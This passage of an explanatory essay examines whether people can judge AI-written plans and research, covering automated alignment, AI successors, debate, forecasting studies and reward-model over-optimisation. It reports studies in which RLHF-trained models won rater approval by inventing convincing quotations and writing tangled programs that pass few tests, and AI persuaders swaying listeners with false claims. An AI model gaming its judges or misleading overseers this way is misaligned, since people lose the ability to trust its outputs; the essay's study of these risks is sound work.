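In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a harder task, answering the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. An agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question and write a paper, which the original researchers then graded. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

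The agents gave up on their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, often after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Another tried a few signals from inside a model, found they did not work, and concluded that no such signal would. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human graders, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A run on one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems.

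This study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The agents' tools also differed from those in the other study. Still, the contrast suggests that a measurable goal made a large difference. The open-ended questions were empirical too, so being able to run experiments was not enough. The agents also had to decide which experiments mattered and when they had enough evidence, without a score to guide them.

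The graders easily recognised bad work, which is encouraging for anyone who has to judge research steps. But they had spent months on the same questions and already had their own answers. Nobody would have that advantage when judging a new safety argument, and an argument with one subtle flaw would be harder to reject than these papers were.

### Handing over to an AI successor

People might not have to judge every conceptual argument themselves if they can choose a successor AI that they trust to judge the arguments for them. In 2025 Josh Clymer proposed choosing this successor by how it changes its mind, in answer to Yudkowsky's question about the essay contest.

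Developers could show an AI a safety argument, then some evidence against it, and check whether the AI's confidence fell about as much as a very reasonable person's would. They could judge this without knowing whether the argument was right. An AI trained to revise its views this way might, after working for a long time, reach better conclusions than its trainers had. Clymer would trust it only if it was not seriously faking good behaviour, looked competent and safe, and seemed likely to stay safe as it worked without people.

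A critic objected that this plan still depends on transfer from checkable tasks. The AI would learn much of its skill from problems with known answers, but people would then rely on it to decide whether the next AI was safe, a question without a known answer. Clymer replied that developers would add a final stage of training on tasks that are hard to check, and that the real disagreement was about this stage. But people would have to provide the feedback in that stage, so their errors could affect the training again.

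Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, including Geoffrey Irving, raise the same difficulty in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). If people cannot grade the real task, they cannot directly measure how well success on an easier task carries over to it. The researchers suggest a partial test in which an AI works on completed research projects whose results appeared after its training data ended, so that people can check its work against answers it has not seen.

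Such a test could show whether an AI revises its views well on questions that people have settled. It would be less informative about questions on which reasonable people share a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, in the ether, a substance supposed to carry light. An AI that learned to update its views like the most reasonable physicists of 1880 might have believed in it too.

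### Where approved steps can lead

Suppose reviewers of a grid plan forecast the value of the finished grid before and after each step. Let V₀ be their forecast at the start and Vₙ their forecast after n steps. The total change is the sum of the changes at each step:

Vₙ − V₀ = (V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁)

If the reviewers approve only steps that do not lower the forecast, and nothing else changes it, every term is zero or more, so they cannot end up with a grid they expect to be worse than the one they started with.

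This protection disappears if they ask whether each step is acceptable by itself. They might accept any change that reduces the grid's spare capacity by no more than 2%. Twenty 2% cuts would remove a third of the spare capacity, since 0.98^20 ≈ 0.67. They would probably have rejected that loss if someone had proposed it all at once. MONA requires the overseer to look ahead partly for this reason.

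Forecasts can also be wrong in the same direction. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten research papers that each provide evidence that a new AI is not scheming. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people initially see a 50% chance that it is scheming, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if it is not. If the papers are independent, the odds of scheming fall to 1 to 2^10, or about 0.1%. If they all rest on one shared assumption and count as only one piece of evidence, the chance is still about 33%, so a reviewer could correctly approve every paper and still approve a dangerous AI.

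Small steps give people a chance to notice such errors. MONA keeps results out of the training reward, but people can still watch them and stop. If the new line fails in its first winter, the country can keep the old coal station open. This works only when the results arrive before the next step and people can still reverse the last one. Early steps can also make the results harder to interpret, as the faulty meters would.

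A series of AI successors has less of this protection. In the kind of programme that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each AI helps produce the evidence that the next one is safe, and people might be unable to undo even the first bad approval. Small chances of error also add up over many approvals, as they do over the many parts of a plan. Dividing the same progress into twice as many steps would reduce the total risk only if it cut the chance of error at each step by more than about half.

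## Whether people can tell good plans from bad before they are carried out

Whether people approve a grid plan one step at a time, judge it in parts, or judge it after a debate, they still have to forecast what each step is worth. Yudkowsky argues that people cannot make such forecasts for the plans that matter most. In his 2022 reply, Christiano called this claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because he thinks that checking work is much easier than producing it in nearly every field of research and development.

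### Checking and producing

When a reader asked for examples, Christiano gave several from fields he had worked in. He said that even a mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. Checking that someone has written good software or built a good graphics chip is easier than doing the job. Physicists can confirm that quantum mechanics explains their observations far more easily than they could have invented it. He expects the same to be true of philosophy papers and ideas about alignment, though he admits the evidence there is less objective.

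Several of these examples come with conditions. To check software, Christiano wants to use it, hear a clear explanation of it and see good tests. To check a machine learning paper, a reader may need the code or an independent replication. He finds the chip example completely clear if the buyer can run experiments on the chip. He is almost as sure about a design that exists only on paper, but says he has less first-hand experience of that. Someone comparing two ten-year grid plans also has only written designs to judge.

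John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, takes the opposite view in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He says that if he researched things in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, carpet or refrigerator, he would usually find faults that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix such faults. He and Christiano once argued at length about portable air conditioners with a single hose. These cool their hot parts with air from the room and blow it out of the window, so warm air leaks into the house to replace it. A buyer standing in front of the machine feels a cold draught. Yudkowsky's thirteenth-century reader could switch on an air conditioner and learn that it works, but would not learn from this that a design with two hoses cools the house better.

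Wentworth expects alignment research that people delegate to AI to have the same kind of hidden faults. He thinks there is almost no chance that checking is generally easy, but some chance that delegating most of the research would succeed anyway.

One commenter replied that looking into popular products mostly reveals clever features they hadn't noticed, and that a buyer only needs a purchase that improves their life, not the best one possible. This is a fair answer for refrigerators and for a grid plan that wastes some money, since such a plan may still be much better than none. It does not cover a plan with a hidden flaw that blacks out the country, and Wentworth's household examples don't show how often people miss flaws that serious.

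In another exchange, Wentworth argued that checking is easy in mathematics and physics because those fields have exact concepts to check with, which alignment research still lacks. Christiano placed alignment research somewhere in the middle and pointed out that recognising good work can be difficult and still be easier than producing it. Both could therefore be partly right. If checking a grid plan took a tenth of the effort of writing one, checking would be easier even if the reviewers were wrong half the time, but someone deciding whether to trust their approval would need to know how often they are wrong.

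Wentworth has a further example, about learning from results. A company has 100 workers, each responsible for one part of an expensive product that it can launch only once. The product needs every part to work, and it fails. A worker who made one part still does not know whether that part was to blame. With invented numbers, if each part independently has a 1% chance of being faulty, the product fails 63% of the time. After a failure, the chance that this worker's part was faulty is only

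0.01 / 0.63 ≈ 1.6%

An investigation might find the fault, but Wentworth notes that it would itself be a large and expensive project. Reviewers of a failed grid plan could learn just as little about most of their judgements, even after waiting ten years for the result.

### The comparison with P and NP

Some people support Christiano's claim with the complexity theory that also underlies debate. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can quickly check, and P is the class of problems that a program can quickly solve. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would mean that checking a solution is sometimes far easier than finding one.

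A yes-or-no problem is in NP if there is a fast test V such that, for every case x,

the answer for x is yes ⇔ some y exists with V(x, y) = 1

In the earlier example of a round trip through every town, x is the road network, y is a proposed route, and V follows the route and counts the towns. This test is fast and exact, so if the network has no such trip, no proposed route will pass, however clever the person who proposes it.

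Wentworth replies that most real problems are not in NP. He cannot write a test for whether a refrigerator is the best one for him by his own long-term values. Even a perfect simulation of him would not help, because neither what he says he wants nor what he chooses quite matches those values. A commenter added that nobody has stated the choice of a refrigerator as a computational problem at all. Until someone defines "best", no program can find the best refrigerator, however long it runs. By contrast, a program can count the solutions of a logical formula by trying every possibility, although this may take impossibly long and there is probably no quick way to check the answer.

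A program can run exact tests on parts of a grid plan, such as whether supply exceeds demand in each of 500 listed scenarios. But a test of whether the plan is good would have to include the weather, prices and politics of the next ten years, as well as the right balance between cheaper electricity and fewer blackouts. People have to use their judgement instead, which is inexact and can be fooled. It can fail even in mathematics. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians generally accepted Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map, and no one refuted it for eleven years.

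The theory of P and NP therefore cannot show how well people judge plans. In several experiments, researchers have measured something close to this by asking people to forecast the results of different options and then carrying out those options.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) followed research ideas about language models from proposal to result. Expert reviewers had scored the ideas in an earlier study. Some came from human researchers and others from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Then 43 researchers each carried out one idea, assigned at random from topics they had chosen, without knowing whether a person or the AI had proposed it. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and could adjust details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Finally, 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't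 know where the ideas came from, scored the finished papers and code from 1 to 10.

| Average score | Effectiveness, before | Effectiveness, after | Overall, before | Overall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 24 AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before the experiments, reviewers clearly preferred the AI's ideas to the human ones. Afterwards, the AI's ideas scored lower, though with only 43 projects this difference could be due to chance. The AI's ideas lost about 1.9 points for effectiveness and the human ideas almost none, and this difference is more reliable. A reward model trained on the first scores would have learned to favour the AI's kind of idea, a preference the results did not support.

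The early scores also did little to identify the best ideas within each group. Their correlation with the later scores for effectiveness was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. AI ideas that reviewers found more exciting on paper tended to get lower excitement scores later, with a correlation of −0.32. These figures are rough because each group was small. Different people also gave the early and later scores, and disagreements between them would weaken the correlations even if both sets of scores were sensible.

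The reviewers' comments help explain the change. Before the experiments, many assumed that the method would work. One wrote that the outcome was hard to predict, but that the idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of the finished work could see whether the method had worked. They also noticed that comparisons with earlier methods were missing and that some methods needed a lot of computing, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked. Some of the faults could have been found from the start. One AI idea, for example, relied on a dataset that did not exist.

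All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, so the results may not apply to other research. The researchers who carried out six of the AI ideas replaced planned human evaluations with automatic ones to save time and money, but excluding those six did not change the main findings.

### Choosing between two research methods

Reviewers who score ideas may be judging novelty or style as well as whether an idea will work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked a narrower question in the same form as an RLHF comparison. They used summaries of pairs of methods from published AI papers, with the results left out, and asked which method in each pair had done better on most of the tests in the paper.

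Twenty-five experts in language technology judged 45 difficult pairs of methods. Five experts judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. The majority of the five chose the better method 48.9% of the time, no better than tossing a coin. Using only the most accurate expert on each topic raised the figure to 60%, but the researchers could identify those experts only by looking at the answers. With only 45 pairs, both percentages could be off by 10 points or more.

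Individual experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time, not much more than the 69% expected if five people tossed coins. Much of the experts' error therefore looks like independent guessing. There were also signs of a shared bias, since mathematically complex methods that did not work often misled people.

The researchers then trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs with known results and gave it a tool for finding relevant papers. The trained system was right on 64.4% of the experts' pairs and 77% of a full test set of 1,585 pairs. Untrained models did about as well as chance on the full set, but the scoring was strict. An answer counted as wrong unless the model chose the same method again when the order of the pair was switched, so a model that guessed separately each time would have scored only 25%. The untrained models tested are also now out of date.

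The trained system also judged 33 pairs based on unpublished projects from the study of AI and human ideas. It was right on 21 (63.6%), too few to rule out luck. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar approach that uses results from public leaderboards. Small models trained this way matched or beat much larger general-purpose ones, but the paper does not test whether their predictions help researchers choose better projects.

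These systems learned from experimental results. If Wen and colleagues had used the experts' choices as training labels instead, about half of the labels on pairs like the 45 would have been wrong. So a model can learn to predict results better than experts do, but the method needs thousands of cases in which someone has tried both options. Researchers can collect these for AI methods because a single paper often tests several, but nobody has results for 6,000 pairs of national grid plans.

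### Gym visits and button presses

People can fail to identify the best plans even when the plans concern human behaviour, which they have watched all their lives and may find easier to predict. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, Milkman, Gromet and colleagues (2021) tested 54 four-week programmes on 61,293 members of an American chain of gyms. About 45% of the programmes increased weekly visits, by between 9% and 27%. The most successful one paid people a tiny reward for coming back after a missed workout. The researchers asked outside judges to forecast the effects, but the forecasts did not identify the best programmes.

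*Megastudy scepticism* (Collins, 2022) reports that behavioural practitioners, public health academics and lay people all expected effects about ten times too large. But Collins thinks it is too early to conclude that these judges could not rank the programmes. Each judge saw only three programmes, so few could compare similar ones. The experiment also could not reliably separate most of the programmes, because their effects were so close together. In a later experiment on messages encouraging vaccination, forecasters considered all 22 messages. Lay people's forecasts had a correlation of 0.6 with the results, but the forecasts of the scientists who had designed the messages had no clear relation to the results. Neither group predicted which message would work best.

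Forecasts were much better in *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017). DellaVigna and Pope paid nearly 10,000 online workers to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, with different incentives, such as a bonus for every 100 points or a comparison with other people. They told 208 academic experts how three of the incentives had worked and asked them to forecast the effects of 15 more. The experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than the forecasts of 96% of the experts.

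Professors did no better than junior academics, and experts who had worked on a topic had no advantage in forecasting it. Undergraduates, business students and online workers ranked the incentives as well as the experts did, but were worse at predicting the size of the effects. In all these groups, one person's ranking had an average correlation of about 0.4 with the true order.

These correlations are easier to compare with the results for research methods after a conversion. If forecasts and results both roughly follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, the chance that the forecast picks the better of two options is

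1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

with the angle in radians. A correlation of 0.4 gives about 63%. In this table, every figure except the experts' 49% comes from the formula, so they are approximate.

| Study | Who judged | What they judged | Chance of picking the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Majority of five experts | AI research methods | 49% |
| Si and colleagues | Expert reviewers | Effectiveness of research ideas | 51% (human ideas), 56% (AI ideas) |
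| DellaVigna and Pope | One forecaster | Incentives for pressing keys | 63% |
| Vaccination study described by Collins | Lay people | Messages encouraging vaccination | 70% |
| DellaVigna and Pope | Average of 208 experts | Incentives for pressing keys | 78% |

Combining judgements helped with the incentives because individual forecasters had some foresight and made different mistakes. Asking more people cannot make up for a lack of foresight, however. If five independent judges are each right 63% of the time, their majority is right about 73% of the time, but if each is right only 49% of the time, the majority is right about 48% of the time.

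### What raters believe about the system

A person comparing plans also has to imagine who will carry them out. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but a driver that makes mistakes is safer on the longer road. A rater who overestimates the car's ability may choose the cliff road, and training may then teach a car that makes mistakes to drive there.

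The researchers tested whether such beliefs change people's choices. One group watched a video of a simulated self-driving car obeying the law and overtaking safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. All three then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, in which one clip was faster and the other more cautious. The researchers removed inattentive participants and evened out the groups, leaving 46 people in each. Those who had seen the crash chose caution more often than those who had seen good driving. The effect was small (p = 0.015), and neither group differed clearly from the people who saw no video. The analysis included only answers that people gave with extreme confidence.

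The same study offers a formula for how much a mistaken belief can cost. In a simplified setting without random errors in people's answers, if a rater misjudges the long-run value of an action by δ, the trained system loses at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight given to each later step compared with the one before it. With γ = 0.99, a misjudgement of 1 point could cost up to 100 points. This is an upper limit, and the actual loss may be much smaller. In a simulated grid with cliffs, raters usually did best when they correctly estimated how often the agent would move at random, but there was an exception. When the agent moved at random 10% of the time, assuming that it never did so gave better results than the correct assumption.

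For a large plan, such beliefs could determine the answer. Suppose a bold grid plan is worth 10 billion more than a cautious one if the AI running the grid makes no serious mistake, but a mistake would cost 200 billion. The bold plan is better only if the chance of a mistake is below 10/200, or 5%. One reviewer has just watched an impressive demonstration and puts the chance at 2%. Another has read about a recent failure and puts it at 10%. They choose different plans even though they agree about the engineering, the costs and what matters. Their comparisons record their choices but not these beliefs, so a reward model fitted to the data could favor narrow safety margins even if reviewers chose bold plans only because they were optimistic about the AI.

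Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the system's known limits and showing them its latest behaviour during training. This is practical for a car that drives a route every few minutes, but nobody can show reviewers in advance how an AI will behave years into running a national grid.

### Where foresight is better

The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate what makes forecasts accurate, but three conditions seem to help. One is fast feedback. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from about chance to 77% after it was trained on thousands of results, and the forecasters of key presses had three results to guide them. Feedback also shows whose judgement to trust. DellaVigna and Pope found that accuracy on one forecast predicted accuracy on others, while academic rank did not. Using forecast accuracy and other measures, they selected the most promising fifth of the undergraduates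 and PhD students, who beat the experts by 15% on forecasts not used to select them.

Outcomes are also easier to predict when the mechanisms behind them are stable. People press keys faster for more money, and the instructions for different incentives varied by only about a paragraph. In AI research, by contrast, the best methods and the models they run on change every year. When Wen and colleagues gave the same training to GPT-3.5, whose knowledge of research ended in 2021, it reached only 53.7%. They suspect that it lacked both recent knowledge and the ability to reason well about new methods.

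Reviewers also judge plans better when they know how plans usually go wrong. A list of common faults might have prompted the reviewers of research proposals to look for missing comparisons and to check that the datasets existed. Engineers use such lists to inspect bridges and aircraft, partly because they learned from earlier failures what to include.

A grid plan can meet these conditions in some parts and not in others. Engineers can forecast tomorrow's demand and find out the next day how accurate they were. They understand how cables overheat and have seen many do so. But nobody gets regular practice at predicting how a neighbouring country will respond to a new undersea cable, or what gas will cost in seven years. Reviewers might reliably pick the better of two cable designs and still do no better than chance when choosing between the plans that use them.

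Even experts with good data can misjudge how far a result will generalize. In *Stability of Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2022) repeated the key-press experiment and found almost the same results, which held across demographic groups. Experts had expected much less stability, and their forecasts were not very informative. Someone using a successful local trial to support a national plan has to make the same kind of forecast, and could be wrong in either direction.

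### Larger plans and hostile authors

The options in these experiments were small and often similar. The research projects took weeks, and the gym programmes differed by a fraction of a visit per week. Reviewers who can't rank such close alternatives might still recognise a disastrous plan, such as closing every power station tomorrow. But planners would usually discard a plan that bad before reviewers saw it. The plans that reach reviewers may all look sensible, with the worst risks in details nobody has thought to check. None of the experiments measured how often people miss a rare, ruinous flaw.

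Also, no one in these experiments wrote an option to deceive the judges. Christiano thinks a company trying its hardest to make computer chips that look useful will typically make useful ones. He accepts that a company could make chips that only look useful, but expects this to be much harder. He also thinks people could recognise a sound argument that the chips were useless more easily than the company could make the fakes, which is a reason to expect an opponent in a debate to help.

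Chips are a favourable case because a buyer can run a program on one and time it. The AI's research ideas could not be tested this way before someone carried them out, and they looked better than they turned out to be, even though nobody had asked the AI to mislead anyone. Training an AI against a judge gives it practice at winning that judge's approval, which could make the gap larger.

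## What happens when a system is trained against the learned judge

A developer usually tests a reward model on outputs that nobody selected for their scores. Training, however, pushes the policy toward outputs that score highly. Some of these are good, but the reward model overrates others, and the test may include hardly any of the overrated ones. A reward model can therefore pass the test and still steer the policy toward overrated outputs.

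### The best of 1,000 plans

Suppose a reward model's score for a grid plan has two parts:

score = true value + error

If the two parts are independent and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the reward model picks the better of two random plans 75% of the time.

Now suppose the policy writes 1,000 plans and submits the one with the highest score. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore scores about

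3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6

points above average. True value and error vary equally, so each supplies half of this lead. The plan is really 2.3 points better than average, half as much as its score suggests. That is still a large improvement, and a longer search would find a better plan.

The result changes if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the reward model's errors are typically 20 times as large on one plan in 100. Its accuracy on random pairs falls only from 75% to about 74.5%. But among 1,000 plans, about ten will have these larger errors, and the highest-scoring plan will nearly always be one of them that the model greatly overrates. That plan scores about 30 points above average, of which only about 0.1 point is true value.

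| Number of plans to choose from | True value of the winner, bell-curve errors | True value of the winner, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the best-scoring plan of 1,000 is worse than the best-scoring plan of ten. This is called over-optimisation: the score keeps rising while real quality falls. The best-scoring plan stays slightly above average only because the errors in this example are unrelated to true value. If the reward model overrated plans that hid the cost of closing power stations, the best-scoring plan could easily be worse than one picked at random.

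### How far training can go

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, then optimised a policy against these models while tracking the gold score.

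They needed a measure of how far optimisation had moved the policy, and used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here y is an output, π(y) is the probability that the optimised policy produces it, and π₀(y) is the probability that the original policy does. The average is over outputs of the optimised policy, and log is the natural logarithm. If the two policies are the same, the KL divergence is 0. If every output the optimised policy writes has become 1,000 times as likely, it is about 6.9. Picking the best of n outputs gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

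Gao and colleagues worked with the square root of this quantity, d = √KL, and fitted one curve for each of two ways of optimising:

| Method | Gain in gold score at distance d |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of n outputs | R(d) = d(α − βd) |
| Reinforcement learning | R(d) = d(α − β log d) |

R is the improvement over the original policy. The constant α reflects how fast real quality rises at first, and β reflects how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the method, the size of the reward model and the amount of data. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, where the gain is 1.25, and falls to zero at d = 5. The reinforcement learning curve falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks.

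Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 outputs, and it accurately predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced over-optimisation, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than guessing. The researchers attributed over-optimisation mostly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better and go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Bell-curve errors alone could not explain the results, because they would never make real quality fall.

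The gold model was right by definition, so the curves don't reflect mistakes by human labelers, such as those who evaluated the robot hand. The researchers also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for systems that could.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, when GPT-4 judges quality. But how far a policy can safely move from its starting point depends on the model. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a training method that does not hold the policy near that point caused severe over-optimisation in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, while models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters moved about as far without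 collapsing.

The 2022 study did not find a clear rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows, the best attainable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit, so a developer with ten times as many comparisons should raise K by only about 2.3 (the natural log of 10). Progress from data alone is very slow. Taken literally, the rule implies that doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons (1,000⁴).

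The rule fitted experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons well, though a large reward model again made the comparisons instead of people. For the smallest reward models, a curve in log M fitted about equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted outputs from a fixed policy, and have not tested the rule by training a policy or with human raters.

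### Training a model to write research plans

One recent experiment comes close to training a system to write consequential plans. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to plan alignment experiments. For each research proposal, Haiku had to describe the best first experiment in up to 1,000 words. The experiment had to be one that a single researcher could finish in about a week without making further design decisions. Ye and Benton used about 300 proposals for training and 60 for testing.

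A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for the human expert. It wrote a detailed report on each plan's strengths and weaknesses and scored the plan from 0 to 100, where 50 meant the work of a typical alignment researcher. Training Haiku directly on these scores raised its expert score by 18 points, but it took on the order of 100,000 expert grades, far more than a human expert could supply. The 18-point gain served as the ceiling, so a method that matched it with fewer grades would recover 100% of the performance gap.

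The researchers first had another copy of Haiku grade the plans, using the expert's instructions. Training against this weak judge recovered 39% of the gap, or about 7 points, before over-optimisation caused the scores the expert gave to fall. The researchers used the expert's grades to choose the best point to stop, so even the 39% depended on the expert. Giving the weak judge a detailed marking guide based on the expert's grading did no better, recovering about 35%.

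The researchers then fine-tuned the weak judge on the expert's full written assessments, including the scores. In the cheaper version of the experiment, the judge started with 3,000 assessments and received 1,500 more after every 250 training steps, on plans the current policy had just written. Haiku closed the whole gap with about a tenth as many expert grades as the direct method.

The written explanations seem to matter, but the evidence comes from a second task, in which a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories. A judge trained on full assessments recovered the whole gap. When the judge was trained on the same number of scores alone, the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps after every update. When Ye and Benton used less data and left out the scores instead of the explanations, the judge did as well as one trained on full assessments. A score of 60 does not show whether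 the expert disliked the plot or the prose, and a judge that infers the wrong reason gives the policy an error to exploit. Ye and Benton did not test a scores-only judge on Haiku's research plans.

The story experiment also showed that an early test can reveal little about a judge. The first version of the judge had seen only stories from the untrained policy, while later versions had seen stories from further on in training. All versions agreed with the expert about equally well on stories close to the original policy's. After several hundred steps of new training from the beginning, the later versions agreed with the expert more than the first did. Two of the later versions enabled a new policy to recover the full gap, but the first version did not.

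The study's most important limit for consequential plans is that nobody carried out any of Haiku's plans. The 18 points measure agreement with a model acting as an expert, not whether the experiments would have worked or been informative. Human reviewers had also liked AI research ideas that later disappointed in practice. If Opus overrated some kind of plan, full recovery would reproduce that mistake.

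The expert was also much more capable than the policy. Ye and Benton chose tasks that experts can judge but don't have time to judge often, whereas Yudkowsky's objection concerns plans that no available expert can judge. The study covered only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method, but it shows that a few thousand high-quality assessments can help a lot.

### When people are the judges

Over-optimisation is easier to fix when people can recognise the bad outputs, but training may also produce outputs that people themselves overrate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this in programming problems and questions about long passages. They trained small language models on rewards meant to approximate human approval, then asked people whether the models' answers were right. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer about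 a passage, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests.

| Task and source of reward | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 43%, 59% | 41%, 65% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 41%, 48% | 47%, 70% |
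| Programs, two simple tests | 31%, 46% | 30%, 48% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers became hardly more accurate. Some models learned to invent convincing quotations and statistics. Others wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests a rater was likely to try. The raters spent about as much time as before, or slightly more.

The experiment had serious flaws, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The reward models for the question task never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. The policy saw only the beginning of the passage, which in about 87% of cases did not contain enough information to answer. When the researchers fixed both problems in one of the two versions of the question task and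 used a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human ratings or rerun the programming experiment, where the code had also truncated about a third of the problems.

The original figures are therefore poor evidence about ordinary chatbot training, and Chandna and colleagues think they are probably much too high. But a judge of consequential plans is in some ways like the reward model that could not see the passage. The judge can assess the argument for a grid plan now, but the facts that would settle which plan is better won't be known for years. When Chandna and colleagues hid the passage again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the reward rose. The missing information made the training nearly useless but did not make the answers worse.

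More recent evidence shows how much approval an AI can win through persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for political positions in text conversations with members of the public. The people included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. The AI systems still moved listeners' opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale. In a separate test, an AI raised more than three times as much extra money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

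The advantage seems to come mostly from how much information the systems can produce. They wrote about 294 words per message, against 54 for the debaters, and replied almost instantly. When the researchers held an AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against the AI. Listeners could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. The correlation between the share of false claims in a conversation and listeners' sense that their partner had lied was 0.05.

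The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. This fading would help someone who could delay or reverse a decision, but it might not help a country that had already begun closing its power stations.

Hackenburg and colleagues instructed these systems to persuade but did not train them against the listeners' verdicts, and the listeners were ordinary survey participants, not engineers reviewing a plan. The study therefore does not show that comparison training produces manipulative plans, but it does show that a policy could gain a lot of approval without improving its plans. Training that rewards approval would reinforce whatever wins it. Reviewers could limit the length of each submission and take their time over it, but a ten-year grid plan needs far more detail than fits in a 50-word message.

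### Remedies and the experts they need

The most direct remedy is fresh feedback, meaning new comparisons of the policy's latest outputs during training. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement learning curve. If the developer covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with fresh comparisons for each, the gain in real quality increases by

βd log k

Four rounds instead of one would add about 1.39βd. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be summed across rounds, which the researchers did not test. The benefit also depends on people judging the new outputs as accurately as the old ones. A grid plan that has passed one reward model may be harder to judge than the plans in the first round.

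Written critiques require even more from the expert, who has to notice what is wrong with a plan and also explain it. But they can make better use of scarce expertise, as they did in the story experiment. Step-by-step approval also depends on an overseer who can predict what each step is worth.

Early stopping takes fewer judgements, but someone has to know when real quality has begun to fall. In experiments with marking guides, Ye and Benton used about 100 expert grades for each check, and the point at which quality fell varied even between similar runs. Many developers instead use a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted like early stopping and gave no better quality at a given distance from the starting point, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings. A developer can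 set the penalty without an expert but needs one to tell whether it is too weak or needlessly strict.

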